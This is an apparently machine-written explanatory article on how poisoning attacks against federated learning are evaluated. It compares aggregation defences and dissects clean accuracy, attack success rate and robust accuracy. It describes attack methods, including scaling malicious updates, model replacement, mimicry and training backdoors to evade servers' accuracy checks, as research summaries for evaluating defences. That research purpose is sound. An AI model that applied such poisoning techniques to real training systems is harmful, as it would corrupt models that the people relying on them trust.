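# Measuring poisoning robustness in federated learning: accuracy on clean data and on poisoned data

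## Federated learning, poisoning attacks and aggregation rules

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the clients' changes. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with phones in mind, since the photos and typed text on a phone are useful for training but often too private to collect. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes applications ranging from Google's Gboard keyboard to drug discovery and the mining of health records.

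Keeping the training data private also prevents the server from checking it. A dishonest client can therefore poison the model by sending back a change that corrupts it for everyone. Researchers have proposed many defences, which they judge mainly by the model's accuracy on ordinary data and its accuracy on data the attacker chooses. Both accuracies depend on how the training works and where the attacker can interfere with it.

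### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, typically 500 to 10,000 of them when the clients are phones. Each round has three steps.

1. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the global model, meaning the shared model in its current state. In practice this is a long list of numbers, the model's parameters.
2. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns an update: the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received.
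3. The server turns the many updates into one by means of an aggregation rule, and adds the result to the global model.

The standard aggregation rule is plain averaging, or FedAvg, from McMahan and colleagues. In terms of updates it reads:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here w(t) is the global model at round t, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples on client k, and n is the total across participating clients. A client with twice as much data therefore has twice the weight.

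The server cannot check the nₖ that each client reports. If nine honest clients report 1,000 examples each and a tenth client falsely reports 9,000, the tenth gets half of the total weight. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warn about such false reports in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give every client equal weight so that false reports have no effect on the weighting. They also point out that some papers use weighted FedAvg as their baseline and others use the unweighted version, so "FedAvg" may refer to different methods in different results tables.

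### What an attacker can do

Researchers usually assume that the attacker controls some clients, either by compromising real ones or by registering fake ones, but does not control the server. The attacker can alter the training data on its clients and let the normal training software run (data poisoning), or it can write the updates itself, using any values it chooses (model poisoning).

Data poisoning takes little skill. The attackers in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) change labels on their own devices and need no knowledge of the model. Model poisoning, in which a compromised client writes its own update, is much stronger. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) compared the two on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Model poisoning needed 8 compromised participants to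 make the attack work half the time, compared with 400 for data poisoning. The main reason is that averaging dilutes each client's update. If 100 clients have equal weight, each one moves the average by only a hundredth of its update, but a client that writes its own update can multiply it by 100 to compensate.

Data poisoning also produces a model update, so a model-poisoning attacker can reproduce anything a data-poisoning attacker does, but not the other way round. A defence tested only on poisoned data has therefore been tested only against the weaker type of attacker.

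Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack aims to make the model useless by lowering its accuracy on all inputs. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, attacked a handwritten-digit classifier this way. With 20 of 100 clients controlled by the attacker, the error rate rose from 11% to 75%, even though the server used a supposedly robust aggregation rule.

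Label flipping is narrower, at least in the form that Tolpegin and colleagues studied. Their malicious clients relabel every picture of an airplane as a bird to try to make the global model mistake airplanes for birds. Fang and colleagues instead used label flipping as an untargeted attack by flipping every class at once (with ten digits, a 3 becomes a 6 and a 0 becomes a 9). It barely affected the same digit classifier that their hand-crafted updates had wrecked.

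A backdoor attack makes the model give an attacker-chosen answer, the target class, on inputs that carry a particular feature, the trigger, while its behavior on all other inputs should look normal. Nguyen and colleagues describe a street-sign detector that works well until someone puts a certain sticker on a stop sign, which the detector then reads as a speed limit. The trigger can be a small pattern of pixels added to the digital image or a feature of the scene itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mention cars with a racing stripe, and *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image-editing model to put black sunglasses on people in the training photos. Scene features are more worrying in practice because nobody has to tamper with the image when the model is in use.

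### Aggregation rules that resist bad updates

Plain averaging offers no protection against poisoning. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client can make any weighted average equal any value it chooses. ("Byzantine" is the distributed computing term for a participant that may behave arbitrarily.) In the proof, the attacker submits an update that cancels the sum of the other updates and adds whatever is needed to reach its target.

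Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum as an alternative. Let n be the number of updates and f the largest number that could be malicious. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps only the update with the smallest total. It counts only near neighbours because otherwise some attackers could send extreme updates to drag the centre of the group away while an accomplice submitted an update exactly at the new centre. Krum's robustness guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n. Discarding all but one update is wasteful, so many practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, which averages several updates with low totals. Multi-Krum had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

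The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest values and the same number of the lowest, then averages the rest. That number should be at least the number of malicious clients. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

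In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a clean "root dataset" of about 100 examples and computes its own update from it each round. Each client's update gets a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between it and the server's update, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all the updates to the length of its own, so attackers gain nothing by multiplying theirs by 100, and averages them with the trust scores as weights. Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning. Cao and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that 100 examples are easy to label by hand and that Google has had its own employees type on Gboard to collect such data. How convincing this is probably depends on the application, since digits are easier to obtain than tumour scans.

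All of these rules require the server to have access to each client's update, so they do not work without modification in systems that use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates.

### One parameter, five updates

To see how the rules behave, suppose four honest clients send updates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for a single parameter. Their average is 0.5. A fifth client is malicious and wants the plain average of all five updates to be −1.2. The five updates must then sum to −6, and the honest ones sum to 2, so the malicious client sends −8.

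| Rule | Honest four only | Fifth client sends −8 | Fifth client sends 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.42 |
| Median | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Trimmed mean (one value off each end) | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The five values in order are −8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The median is 0.3. The trimmed mean drops −8 and 0.9 and averages the other three, which gives about 0.37. Both rules move the parameter in the right direction, whereas the ordinary mean reverses it.

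In the last column, the attacker sends a modest 0.1. The median and the trimmed mean are exactly the same as before, because the malicious value is still the lowest and how low it is doesn't affect them. Both results are still too low, and here the undefended mean is closest to 0.5. Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean exploits this weakness. For every parameter, the malicious clients send values just beyond the honest extreme, on the side opposite to the direction of learning, so that small errors in the same direction add up over many rounds.

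*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments on full-size models. Plain averaging stayed accurate under mild attacks, but its accuracy collapsed under large ones. Multi-Krum withstood the large attacks but failed under stealthy ones.

### Non-IID data

Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all assume that honest updates are similar. This is reasonable if every client's data is a random sample from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or IID). Real clients have non-IID data, meaning that the distribution differs from client to client. A children's hospital, for example, sees different diseases from a veterans' hospital. Honest updates then point in different directions, and the server may be unable to tell an honest client with unusual data from an attacker.

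*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which aggregation rules fail badly without any attacker. In a group with an odd number of clients, about half have the value +1 and the rest have −1. The true average is close to zero, but the median and Krum must both return +1 or −1.

The same thing happened in training. With 20 honest clients and a handwritten-digit dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy on non-IID data. Krum reached 89.90% and the median 80.36%, which corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. On IID data, Krum and the median both scored nearly 98%.

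An attacker can exploit this without sending unusual updates. In the "mimic" attack from the same paper, 5 of 25 clients copy the update of one honest client, so no filter can distinguish the copies from the original. Krum's accuracy on non-IID data fell to 37%, compared with 93% for plain averaging. The proposed remedy is to average the updates in small random groups first, which makes the inputs more alike, but each malicious update then contaminates its whole group.

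Non-IID data does not always help the attacker. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which some backdoor attacks became weaker as the clients' data grew more varied.

Most researchers simulate non-IID clients by splitting a standard dataset unevenly. They often draw each split from a Dirichlet distribution, where a smaller value of the parameter α makes the clients' data more skewed. Dao and colleagues use 0.5 for their synthetic splits, and the survey treats 0.1 as severe skew. A few datasets have natural divisions, such as FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset that researchers can split by writer.

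### A few institutions or very many devices

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-silo from cross-device federations. A cross-silo federation has roughly 2 to 100 clients, usually organisations such as hospitals or banks. A cross-device federation may have millions or even billions of phones, of which the server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 per round. According to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), usually every client takes part in each cross-silo round, while only a tiny fraction takes part in each cross-device round.

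This matters a good deal for poisoning. A malicious hospital can push the model in the same direction every round, while a malicious phone may get one chance or none, and honest clients will then continue training over its changes. But sampling also makes the number of attackers in each round random. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random each round, as in one of Dao and colleagues' set-ups. About a third of rounds will contain no malicious clients, but about one in 120 will contain four or more. With ten updates, Krum's guarantee covers at most three malicious clients. Over 300 rounds, their number would exceed that limit two or three times on average.

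### Validation data and test data

An evaluator needs two sets of data that played no part in training: a validation set for making choices, such as which version of a model to keep or when to stop training, and a test set used only for reporting the final result. If the same examples are used for both, the reported figure will tend to be too good, because the choices already favoured whatever happened to score well on them.

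Some federated learning defences use data that shapes the model and so should be kept out of the test set. In one defence that Fang and colleagues tried, the server checks in every round how each client's update affects the error on a validation set, and rejects the updates that do the most harm. That validation set should not be reused for testing, and neither should FLTrust's root dataset. Evaluations should at least keep test images out of every client's training data, as Tolpegin and colleagues did, but Dao and colleagues found that the evaluation of Neurotoxin, a well-known backdoor attack, used the same dataset for poisoned training and for testing.

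Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the global model labels correctly, and it measures how well the model still does its job. For an untargeted attack, it also largely measures whether the attack succeeded, since the attacker wants the model to fail at that job. A backdoor attacker wants the model to work well enough that people keep using it, so the evaluator also has to test inputs that carry the trigger to see whether the attack succeeded.

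## What clean accuracy shows and what it misses

To compute clean accuracy, an evaluator runs the global model on n unaltered test inputs and counts the correct answers:

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ; w) = yᵢ]

Here f(xᵢ; w) is the label that the model with parameters w gives to input xᵢ, and yᵢ is the true label. The bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. A model that labels 8,400 of 10,000 test images correctly has a clean accuracy of 84%.

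Untargeted attacks aim to lower clean accuracy, and researchers have used it to measure such attacks from early on. In 2019 Fang and colleagues reported the testing error rate, which is one minus clean accuracy. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) still described the attacker's goal as a final model that gets so many clean inputs wrong that its owner eventually abandons it. The practical floor is random guessing, which scores about 10% with ten equally common classes and 1% with a hundred.

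### Attack impact and defence cost

An accuracy of 84% under attack means little without something to compare it to. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) defines attack impact as the clean accuracy an aggregation rule reaches without the attack minus the clean accuracy it reaches under attack. This measures the damage the attacker does, but leaves out the accuracy lost because the rule discards or distorts honest updates, which happens even without an attack. That loss is the clean accuracy of plain averaging minus that of the robust rule, both measured without an attack.

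Suppose plain averaging scores 92% without an attack, while a robust rule scores 86% without an attack and 84% under attack.

- Attack impact: 86 − 84 = 2 points
- Defence cost: 92 − 86 = 6 points
- Total loss: 92 − 84 = 8 points

Users of the rule would get a model 8 points less accurate than one trained with no defence and no attacker. A paper that reported only the attack impact would omit this loss and make the rule look nearly perfect.

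Whether the rule is worth using despite the 6-point drop in clean accuracy depends on a fourth number, the accuracy of plain averaging under the same attack. If that is 40%, the rule raises accuracy by 44 points when an attack happens and lowers it by 6 points when none does, so on average the rule is better if the chance of an attack is above 6/50, or 12%. This treats every point of accuracy as equally valuable, which is doubtful for, say, a medical model. If the attack is so weak that plain averaging still scores 90%, the rule lowers accuracy with or without an attack.

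The amount of clean accuracy lost to a defence varies greatly. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared aggregation rules without any attackers on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small photos in ten classes, divided among 1,000 clients with non-IID data.

| Rule | Clean accuracy (%) | Defence cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6 | n/a |
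| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 0.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 | 0.4 |
| Median | 84.2 | 2.4 |
| Bulyan (Krum-style selection, then a trimmed mean) | 81.1 | 5.5 |
| Krum | 46.9 | 39.7 |

Krum loses so much clean accuracy because it discards every update but one. Defences that try to identify and exclude malicious clients have a related problem, since they also exclude honest clients by mistake. According to *FedSurrogate* (2026), which proposes its own backdoor defence, many existing defences do this often enough to weaken the global model substantially. *FedSurrogate* reports clean accuracy within 3 percentage points of FedAvg's. This comparison is more useful than attack impact alone because it includes the accuracy lost to the defence itself.

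Accuracy lost to an attack can be hard to separate from accuracy lost to the defence. Khan and colleagues designed an attack on FLDetector, a defence that removes clients whose updates depart from what their past behaviour predicts. In one run on clothing images, with 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector wrongly flagged 62% of the honest clients. Any accuracy lost by removing honest clients counts as attack impact because it appears only under attack, even though the defence removed them.

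Ranking rules by attack impact can also mislead. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked several rules on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, tailoring the attack to each rule. Krum went from 53.5% to 9.9%, an attack impact of 43.6 points. The trimmed mean went from 67.7% to 21.9%, an impact of 45.8 points. Krum fell to about what random guessing would score, yet it ranks as slightly more robust by attack impact because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Their comparison covers seven robust rules but not plain averaging, so readers cannot work out the defence cost from it.

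Attack impact can even be negative. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested an attack called LIE ("a little is enough"), which sends the average of the honest updates plus a small perturbation. On Purchase, a dataset with 100 classes, it raised Krum's accuracy from 62.1% to 77.9%, an attack impact of −15.8 points. They attribute this to regularisation, since a little noise can stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. Another plausible reason is that whenever Krum picked a malicious update, it got something close to the average of many honest clients' updates instead of a single client's update. Either way, the negative impact is more a sign of Krum's low accuracy without an attack than of robustness. The trimmed mean scored 92.0% on the same data with no attack.

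### Why high clean accuracy does not rule out a backdoor

If a share q of the clean test inputs contains the trigger, two models that give the same answers on all other inputs can differ in clean accuracy by at most q. When the trigger is a pixel pattern that the attacker adds, q is practically zero, so the model's answers on triggered inputs have almost no effect on its clean accuracy.

If the trigger is a feature of the scene, a few clean test images may contain it, so q is small but not zero. With 5 striped cars among 10,000 test images, a backdoor that mislabels all of them lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. At an accuracy near 84%, the sampling error on a test set of this size is about 0.4 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

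In most of the experiments in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), a single malicious client tried to make the global model mislabel one chosen example, such as by classifying a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. One additional error in 10,000 test examples lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

An attacker also has good reason to keep clean accuracy high. Bagdasaryan and colleagues defined a successful attack as one that achieves high accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor task, so their attacker trained on a mix of correctly labelled and backdoored examples. When the server selected a single attacker in a single round, that was enough to give the global model 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. The attacker could thus replace the global model with one that performed the main task equally well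 but also contained the backdoor.

A clean-accuracy check also does little to stop an attacker who knows about it. In Bhagoji and colleagues' set-up, the server could test how each client's update alone would affect accuracy on clean data and look for statistically unusual updates. These checks could catch the basic attack in every round. The researchers then added the checks to the malicious client's training objective, and the new updates escaped detection in most rounds. A further refinement of the attack escaped in almost all of them.

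Recent results show that clean accuracy can also miss attacks with more realistic triggers. *Beyond Corner Patches* includes an experiment on German traffic signs with eight clients, two of them malicious, in which the trigger was a small blue cap above a stop sign. Under plain averaging, clean accuracy rose from 96.80% with only the six honest clients to 97.35% when the attackers joined. The attack success rate, roughly the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, was 100%.

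The malicious clients may really have raised clean accuracy, because they also trained on some correctly labelled images, which gave the global model more data to learn from. But this makes the six-client run a poor baseline for measuring the attack's impact, since it lacks the attackers' clean data as well as their poison. A fairer baseline would keep all eight clients and make them all honest, and that run might well have scored above 97.35%.

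Low clean accuracy doesn't show that a model is protected, either. In the same experiment, a defence called FilterFL had a clean accuracy of 78.85% with only honest clients, 18 points below plain averaging. Under attack, its clean accuracy was 72.85%, and the backdoor still worked 90% of the time.

Clean accuracy is also a poor way to tell good backdoor defences from bad ones. *ProtegoFed* (2026) compares nine defences for language models that many clients fine-tune together. All but one kept clean accuracy at a comparable level, yet they differed greatly in how well they removed the backdoor.

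A sudden change in clean accuracy can still reveal a careless attacker. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) observed that a model-replacement attack raised clean accuracy from 39.21% to 74.11% in one round, presumably because the attacker's substitute was much better trained than the global model at that point. A server operator who tracks accuracy from round to round would have good reason to investigate such a jump. Lai and colleagues' own attack produced no comparable jump, so a smooth accuracy curve is weak evidence of safety.

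### Classes and clients behind the average

Clean accuracy has a blind spot for untargeted attacks too, because it is an average over whatever the test set contains. With C classes it equals

overall accuracy = Σ_c p_c · a_c

where p_c is the share of test inputs that belong to class c and a_c is the model's accuracy on them. If one class makes up half of the test set, it determines half of the score. Mean per-class accuracy, (1/C) Σ_c a_c, gives every class the same weight. The two are equal when the classes are equally common.

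Khan and colleagues showed how far they can diverge. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and trimmed-mean aggregation, and attacked it with the method of Fang and colleagues. They then repeated the experiment after removing 90% of the examples of every class except class 0, which left 5,000 training images of class 0 and 500 of each other class.

| Accuracy (%) | Balanced, no attack | Balanced, attack | Imbalanced, no attack | Imbalanced, attack |
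|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 70.82 | 42.66 | 68 | 48 |
| Mean per class | 70.82 | 42.66 | 52 | 27 |
| Class 0 only | 75.8 | 17.3 | 86.2 | 64.3 |

Much of the imbalanced system's overall accuracy after the attack comes from class 0. The per-class figures imply that its average accuracy on the other nine classes fell by more than half, from about 48% to about 23%. The system still looks more robust by overall accuracy, because it lost 20 points instead of 28 and ended up with the higher score.

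If the test set has the same mix of classes as the training set, a model that always answered "class 0" would score about 53% overall, better than the attacked model's 48%, but its mean per-class accuracy would be 10%. Class imbalance also inflated the median's 80% accuracy in Karimireddy and colleagues' digit experiment.

The experiment does not show that imbalance makes a model more vulnerable. Removing the images cut the training set from 50,000 to 9,500, so the lower per-class accuracy partly reflects a lack of data. The attack lowered per-class accuracy by 25 points, slightly less than the 28 points on balanced data. Class 0 had 5,000 training images in both versions, yet the attack lowered its accuracy by 58.5 points in the balanced version and only 21.9 in the imbalanced one. This is probably because a damaged model defaults to the most common class. In a fraud detector or a tumour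 classifier, that class is usually "nothing wrong", and people care about the rare class.

Averaging over clients can similarly hide low accuracy for some of them. An average of 66% can mean that every client gets 66%, or that two thirds of the clients get 84% and the rest get 30%. Khan and colleagues measured individual clients' accuracy on FEMNIST, with the data split by writer, using 300 clients, 60 of them malicious, and again the trimmed mean. Without an attack, the global model scored 82%, and the individual clients' accuracies varied a good deal but clustered around that figure. Under attack, the global model scored 66%, and most clients scored below that.

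Most clients can score below the average if a minority do much better than the rest, or if clients with more test examples do better, since they count for more in a pooled score. In either case, the typical user gets lower accuracy than the headline figure.

Khan and colleagues found a starker example with FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack. It raised the global model's accuracy from 66% to 74%, but it requires the malicious clients to be identified first. When they assumed that half of the malicious clients were missed and half of the honest ones were excluded, every client ended up below 66%, the attacked model's overall accuracy.

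Per-client results are rare. Only two of the 50 papers on defences that Khan and colleagues surveyed reported them. A median and a figure for the worst-off tenth of clients would fit in any table, so lack of space is a poor excuse for reporting only a single number.

Backdoors also affect clients unequally. Lai and colleagues therefore compute clean accuracy and attack success separately for each client, on that client's own test data, before averaging:

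average over clients = (1/N) Σᵢ (correct answers for client i / test inputs of client i)

For the attack success rate, a prediction counts as "correct" when the model gives a triggered input the attacker's label. Every client counts equally here, however much data it has. The honest clients are then sorted by a score, the sum of their clean accuracy and attack success rate. A high score marks a client whose model works well on clean data and gives the attacker's label when the trigger is present, which is the outcome a backdoor attacker wants.

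On FEMNIST, the attack success rates in the sorted groups were as follows.

| Honest clients, sorted by score | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98.49 |
| Rest of the top 25% | 67.11 |
| Rest of the top 50% | 58.21 |
| Bottom 50% | 31.60 |

The backdoor's average success rate, weighted by group size, is about 47%. The backdoor almost always worked for some clients, but a reader who saw only the average might think it worked about half the time for everyone.

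When clients are sorted by attack success rate and that same rate is then reported for each group, some clients will be at the top by luck. FEMNIST has about 237 examples per client in this set-up, and 15% of them, or about 36, are for testing. With 36 test examples, an attack success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. Errors of that size cannot produce a spread from 32% to 98%, though they probably inflate the figure for the top 1%. Lai and colleagues also found a cause other than luck. The clients in the top group had a mix of labels much like that of the attacker's data (a cosine similarity of 0.95, against 0.85 for the bottom half), so their honest updates pointed in much the same direction as the malicious ones.

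### One validation set with three jobs

Clean accuracy comes out too high if the data used to measure it was already used to guide the defence or to choose which round's model to report.

Fang and colleagues tried a defence in which the server rejects the updates that do the most harm on a validation set. With a validation set of 1,000 images, for example, the server is in effect training on those images, although it never computes an update from them. Over hundreds of rounds it selects for what works on them, and some of that improvement will not carry over to other images. Plain averaging does not use the validation images, so it gets no such advantage. Scoring both methods on these images therefore favours the defence and understates how much clean accuracy it loses.

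The effect of picking the best round is easier to calculate. Suppose training has levelled off and the models from the last 200 rounds each have a true accuracy of 84%. On 1,000 images, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 200 would score about 87% by chance alone. With 10,000 images, it would score about 85%. In practice, successive models make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller, but it could still distort a measured attack impact of 2 points.

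Attack impact is a difference between two runs, and the inflation from picking the best round in each cancels out only if both runs fluctuate equally. Attacked runs often fluctuate more, so picking the best round inflates their accuracy more and understates the attack impact.

Bhagoji and colleagues used the same data for validation and testing. They wrote the server's accuracy check as a sum over the test set, described their 10,000 held-out clothing images as a "test/validation set", and stopped training once the model reached 91% accuracy on the test set or ran out of rounds. Any run that reaches the threshold will therefore report about 91%, with or without an attacker. The number of rounds it needed would be more informative. This weakens the claim that the attacked model performs as well as one trained without an attacker, but it doesn't undermine their main result, which is about whether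 the model mislabels the chosen image.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also took the best model over all rounds, but they chose it by its accuracy on validation data and kept separate data for testing. Their number is still optimistic because it describes the best moment of the run. Xie and colleagues give an example on handwritten digits, in which Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean caused a high error rate for nearly the first 1,000 rounds and then faded as the malicious updates began to cancel each other out. The best round would show almost no damage. Reporting that round is reasonable if people only ever use the finished model. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that federated models keep receiving updates while they are in use, and anyone relying on this one during the first 1,000 rounds would have been exposed to the high error rate. A server without clean data of its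 own also could not have identified the best round.

Averaging accuracy over many late rounds avoids selecting a single round. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) reports the mean over the last 100 of 200 rounds, along with the standard deviation, which shows how much accuracy fluctuates. Neither figure would reveal a temporary collapse early in training, so a plot of accuracy by round is a useful addition.

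The better remedy for reuse is to split the data before training starts. For several of their datasets, Khan and colleagues divided each client's examples into training, test and validation sets in the ratio 10:1:1, pooled the validation sets to tune their settings, and reported accuracy only on the test data. A defence that uses clean data in every round needs an additional, separate set. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) took care to prevent this kind of leakage when they tested defences that rely on a small trusted dataset. They still found that utility could rise while the backdoor remained.

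## Accuracy on poisoned data: three quantities under one name

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, report a "poison test accuracy" of 99.7% for an image classifier after an attacker changed 3% of its training labels. This means that the attack nearly always worked. Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues (2026), in *FedEDAuth*, report a "poisoned accuracy" of 93.01% for a federated model that checks photos of computer chips for counterfeits. Despite the similar name, this figure means that the attacked model still did its normal job well.

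"Accuracy on poisoned data" can stand for any of three quantities:

- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of poisoned test inputs that get the attacker's label.
- Robust accuracy is the share of the same inputs that get their true label.
- Clean accuracy under attack involves a poisoned model but unaltered inputs.

A defender wants a low ASR and high values of the other two, so "90% on poisoned data" without further detail could be very good or very bad, and a rise in the figure could be an improvement or a decline. Readers need to know whether the test inputs were poisoned and, if so, which label counted as correct.

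### The attacker's label and the true label

To measure a backdoor, an evaluator adds the trigger to test inputs whose true label is not the target class. Let T(x) be the input x with the trigger added, t the target class, and N the number of such inputs. Then

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(T(xᵢ); w) = t]

robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(T(xᵢ); w) = yᵢ]

where both sums run only over inputs with yᵢ ≠ t. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) already defined ASR this way, as the probability that a triggered input gets the target label given that its true label is a different one. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) uses the same formula for attacks that send every other class to a single target.

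The names vary more than the formula does. Nguyen and colleagues treat "backdoor task accuracy" as a synonym for ASR. Dey and Islam's "poison test accuracy" is also an ASR, though they compute it only on the class that the attacker wants misclassified. The abbreviation BA often means backdoor accuracy, which should be low after a successful defence. But in *STAR-FL* (2026), which proposes a federated defence, BA means "base class accuracy", the accuracy on the class under attack, which should be high.

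Robust accuracy appears less often. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, take the term from BackdoorBench, a general backdoor benchmark. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different information about the same people, such as credit records at one firm and health records at another. The paper argues that a defence that tries to restore correct predictions has failed if the predictions are still wrong, and it finds that three defences advertised as recovering the original predictions did not. A paper that reported only the ASR could have counted all three as successes.

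Every triggered input gets the target label, its true label or some other wrong label, so over inputs from outside the target class

ASR + robust accuracy + share of other errors = 1

With two classes, the attacker's target is the only wrong label, so robust accuracy is exactly 1 − ASR. With more classes, robust accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 − ASR. Three invented models with ten equally common classes show how wide that range is.

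| Response to triggered inputs | ASR (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Other errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ignores the trigger | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| The trigger confuses it | 1 | 30 | 69 |
| Answers "ship" to everything (target: "bird") | 0 | 11 | 89 |

A model that is useless on every input can have the best (lowest) attack success rate (ASR). In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on KUHAR, a dataset with 18 classes, an attack called VILLAIN had an ASR of 0.04%, which looks like near-perfect robustness. But the attack cut clean accuracy from 62.93% to 12.43%. It failed as a backdoor, yet did more damage than most untargeted attacks do.

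Whether the other errors matter depends on the application. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) tests a federated intrusion detector that sorts network traffic into 15 classes, and its ASR is the share of triggered attack traffic that the model classifies as Normal. If the model mistakes one type of attack for another, an alarm still goes off, so ASR comes closer to measuring the harm than robust accuracy does. For a car reading a stop sign, most wrong answers are dangerous, whether or not the attacker chose them. Reporting both figures requires no extra testing, since both come from the same predictions.

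### Clean images, poisoned model

Lodge and colleagues' federation had 50 clients. The attackers controlled five, which together held 4.46% of the training data, and added faint scratches to every photo those clients held, of genuine and counterfeit chips alike. The results under three aggregation rules were as follows.

| Rule | Clean accuracy (%) | Poisoned accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
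| FedAvg | 94.47 | 93.01 | 1.46 |
| FedTrim (trimmed mean) | 93.33 | 92.18 | 1.15 |
| Krum | 83.42 | 78.73 | 4.69 |

The table's caption contrasts "non-poisoned and poisoned models", so the columns differ in the model and presumably not in the test images. On that reading, "poisoned accuracy" is clean accuracy under attack, and the drop is the attack impact. The 93.01% therefore doesn't show that the attacker had almost total control, as it would if it were an ASR, or that the scratches hardly ever fool the model, as it would if it were robust accuracy.

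The drops are also small in absolute terms. The test set is 15% of 6,387 images, or about 958, so FedAvg's drop of 1.46 points amounts to 14 images. The trimmed mean has the smallest drop, but FedAvg is more accurate both with and without the attack.

According to Lodge and colleagues, the attacker wants counterfeit chips to pass as genuine. Overall accuracy cannot show whether that happened, because it also counts genuine chips that the model rejects. An ASR would measure it directly, as the share of counterfeit test chips that the model accepts when the scratches are added to them. The ASR would need a baseline, because the model missed about 5% of the counterfeits even after the *FedEDAuth* defence had removed all five malicious clients.

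### Counting inputs that already belong to the target class

The condition yᵢ ≠ t is easy to forget, and leaving it out can make a good defence look mediocre. If the target class is "bird" and the model labels a triggered photo of a bird "bird", the label is correct, but a script without the condition counts it as a successful attack.

Let π be the target class's share of the test inputs, and r the rate at which its triggered inputs receive the target label. A script that counts all inputs then reports

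measured rate = π·r + (1 − π)·ASR

In a test set of 1,000 images with ten equally common classes, π = 0.1. If r = 0.9 and the true ASR is 1%, the model labels 90 of the 100 birds and 9 of the 900 other images as "bird". The script then reports 99 out of 1,000, or 9.9%, which is nearly ten times the true rate.

The error equals π·(r − ASR), so it is largest when the ASR is low and almost disappears when the ASR is high. With r = 0.9, a true ASR of 95% would be reported as 94.5%. The mistake therefore has little effect on the results of papers that propose attacks, but it can seriously distort comparisons of defences. If two defences have ASRs of 1% and 5%, including the target class raises these to 9.9% and 13.5%, which reduces a fivefold difference to a factor of about 1.4.

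The number of classes also matters. The same 1% becomes 1.9% with 100 equally common classes and 45.5% with two. A reader could easily take 45.5% to mean that the backdoor works almost half the time.

If the target class is included, the three shares also no longer always sum to 1. A triggered bird that the model classifies as "bird" counts towards both ASR and robust accuracy, so these two alone can add up to more than 1.

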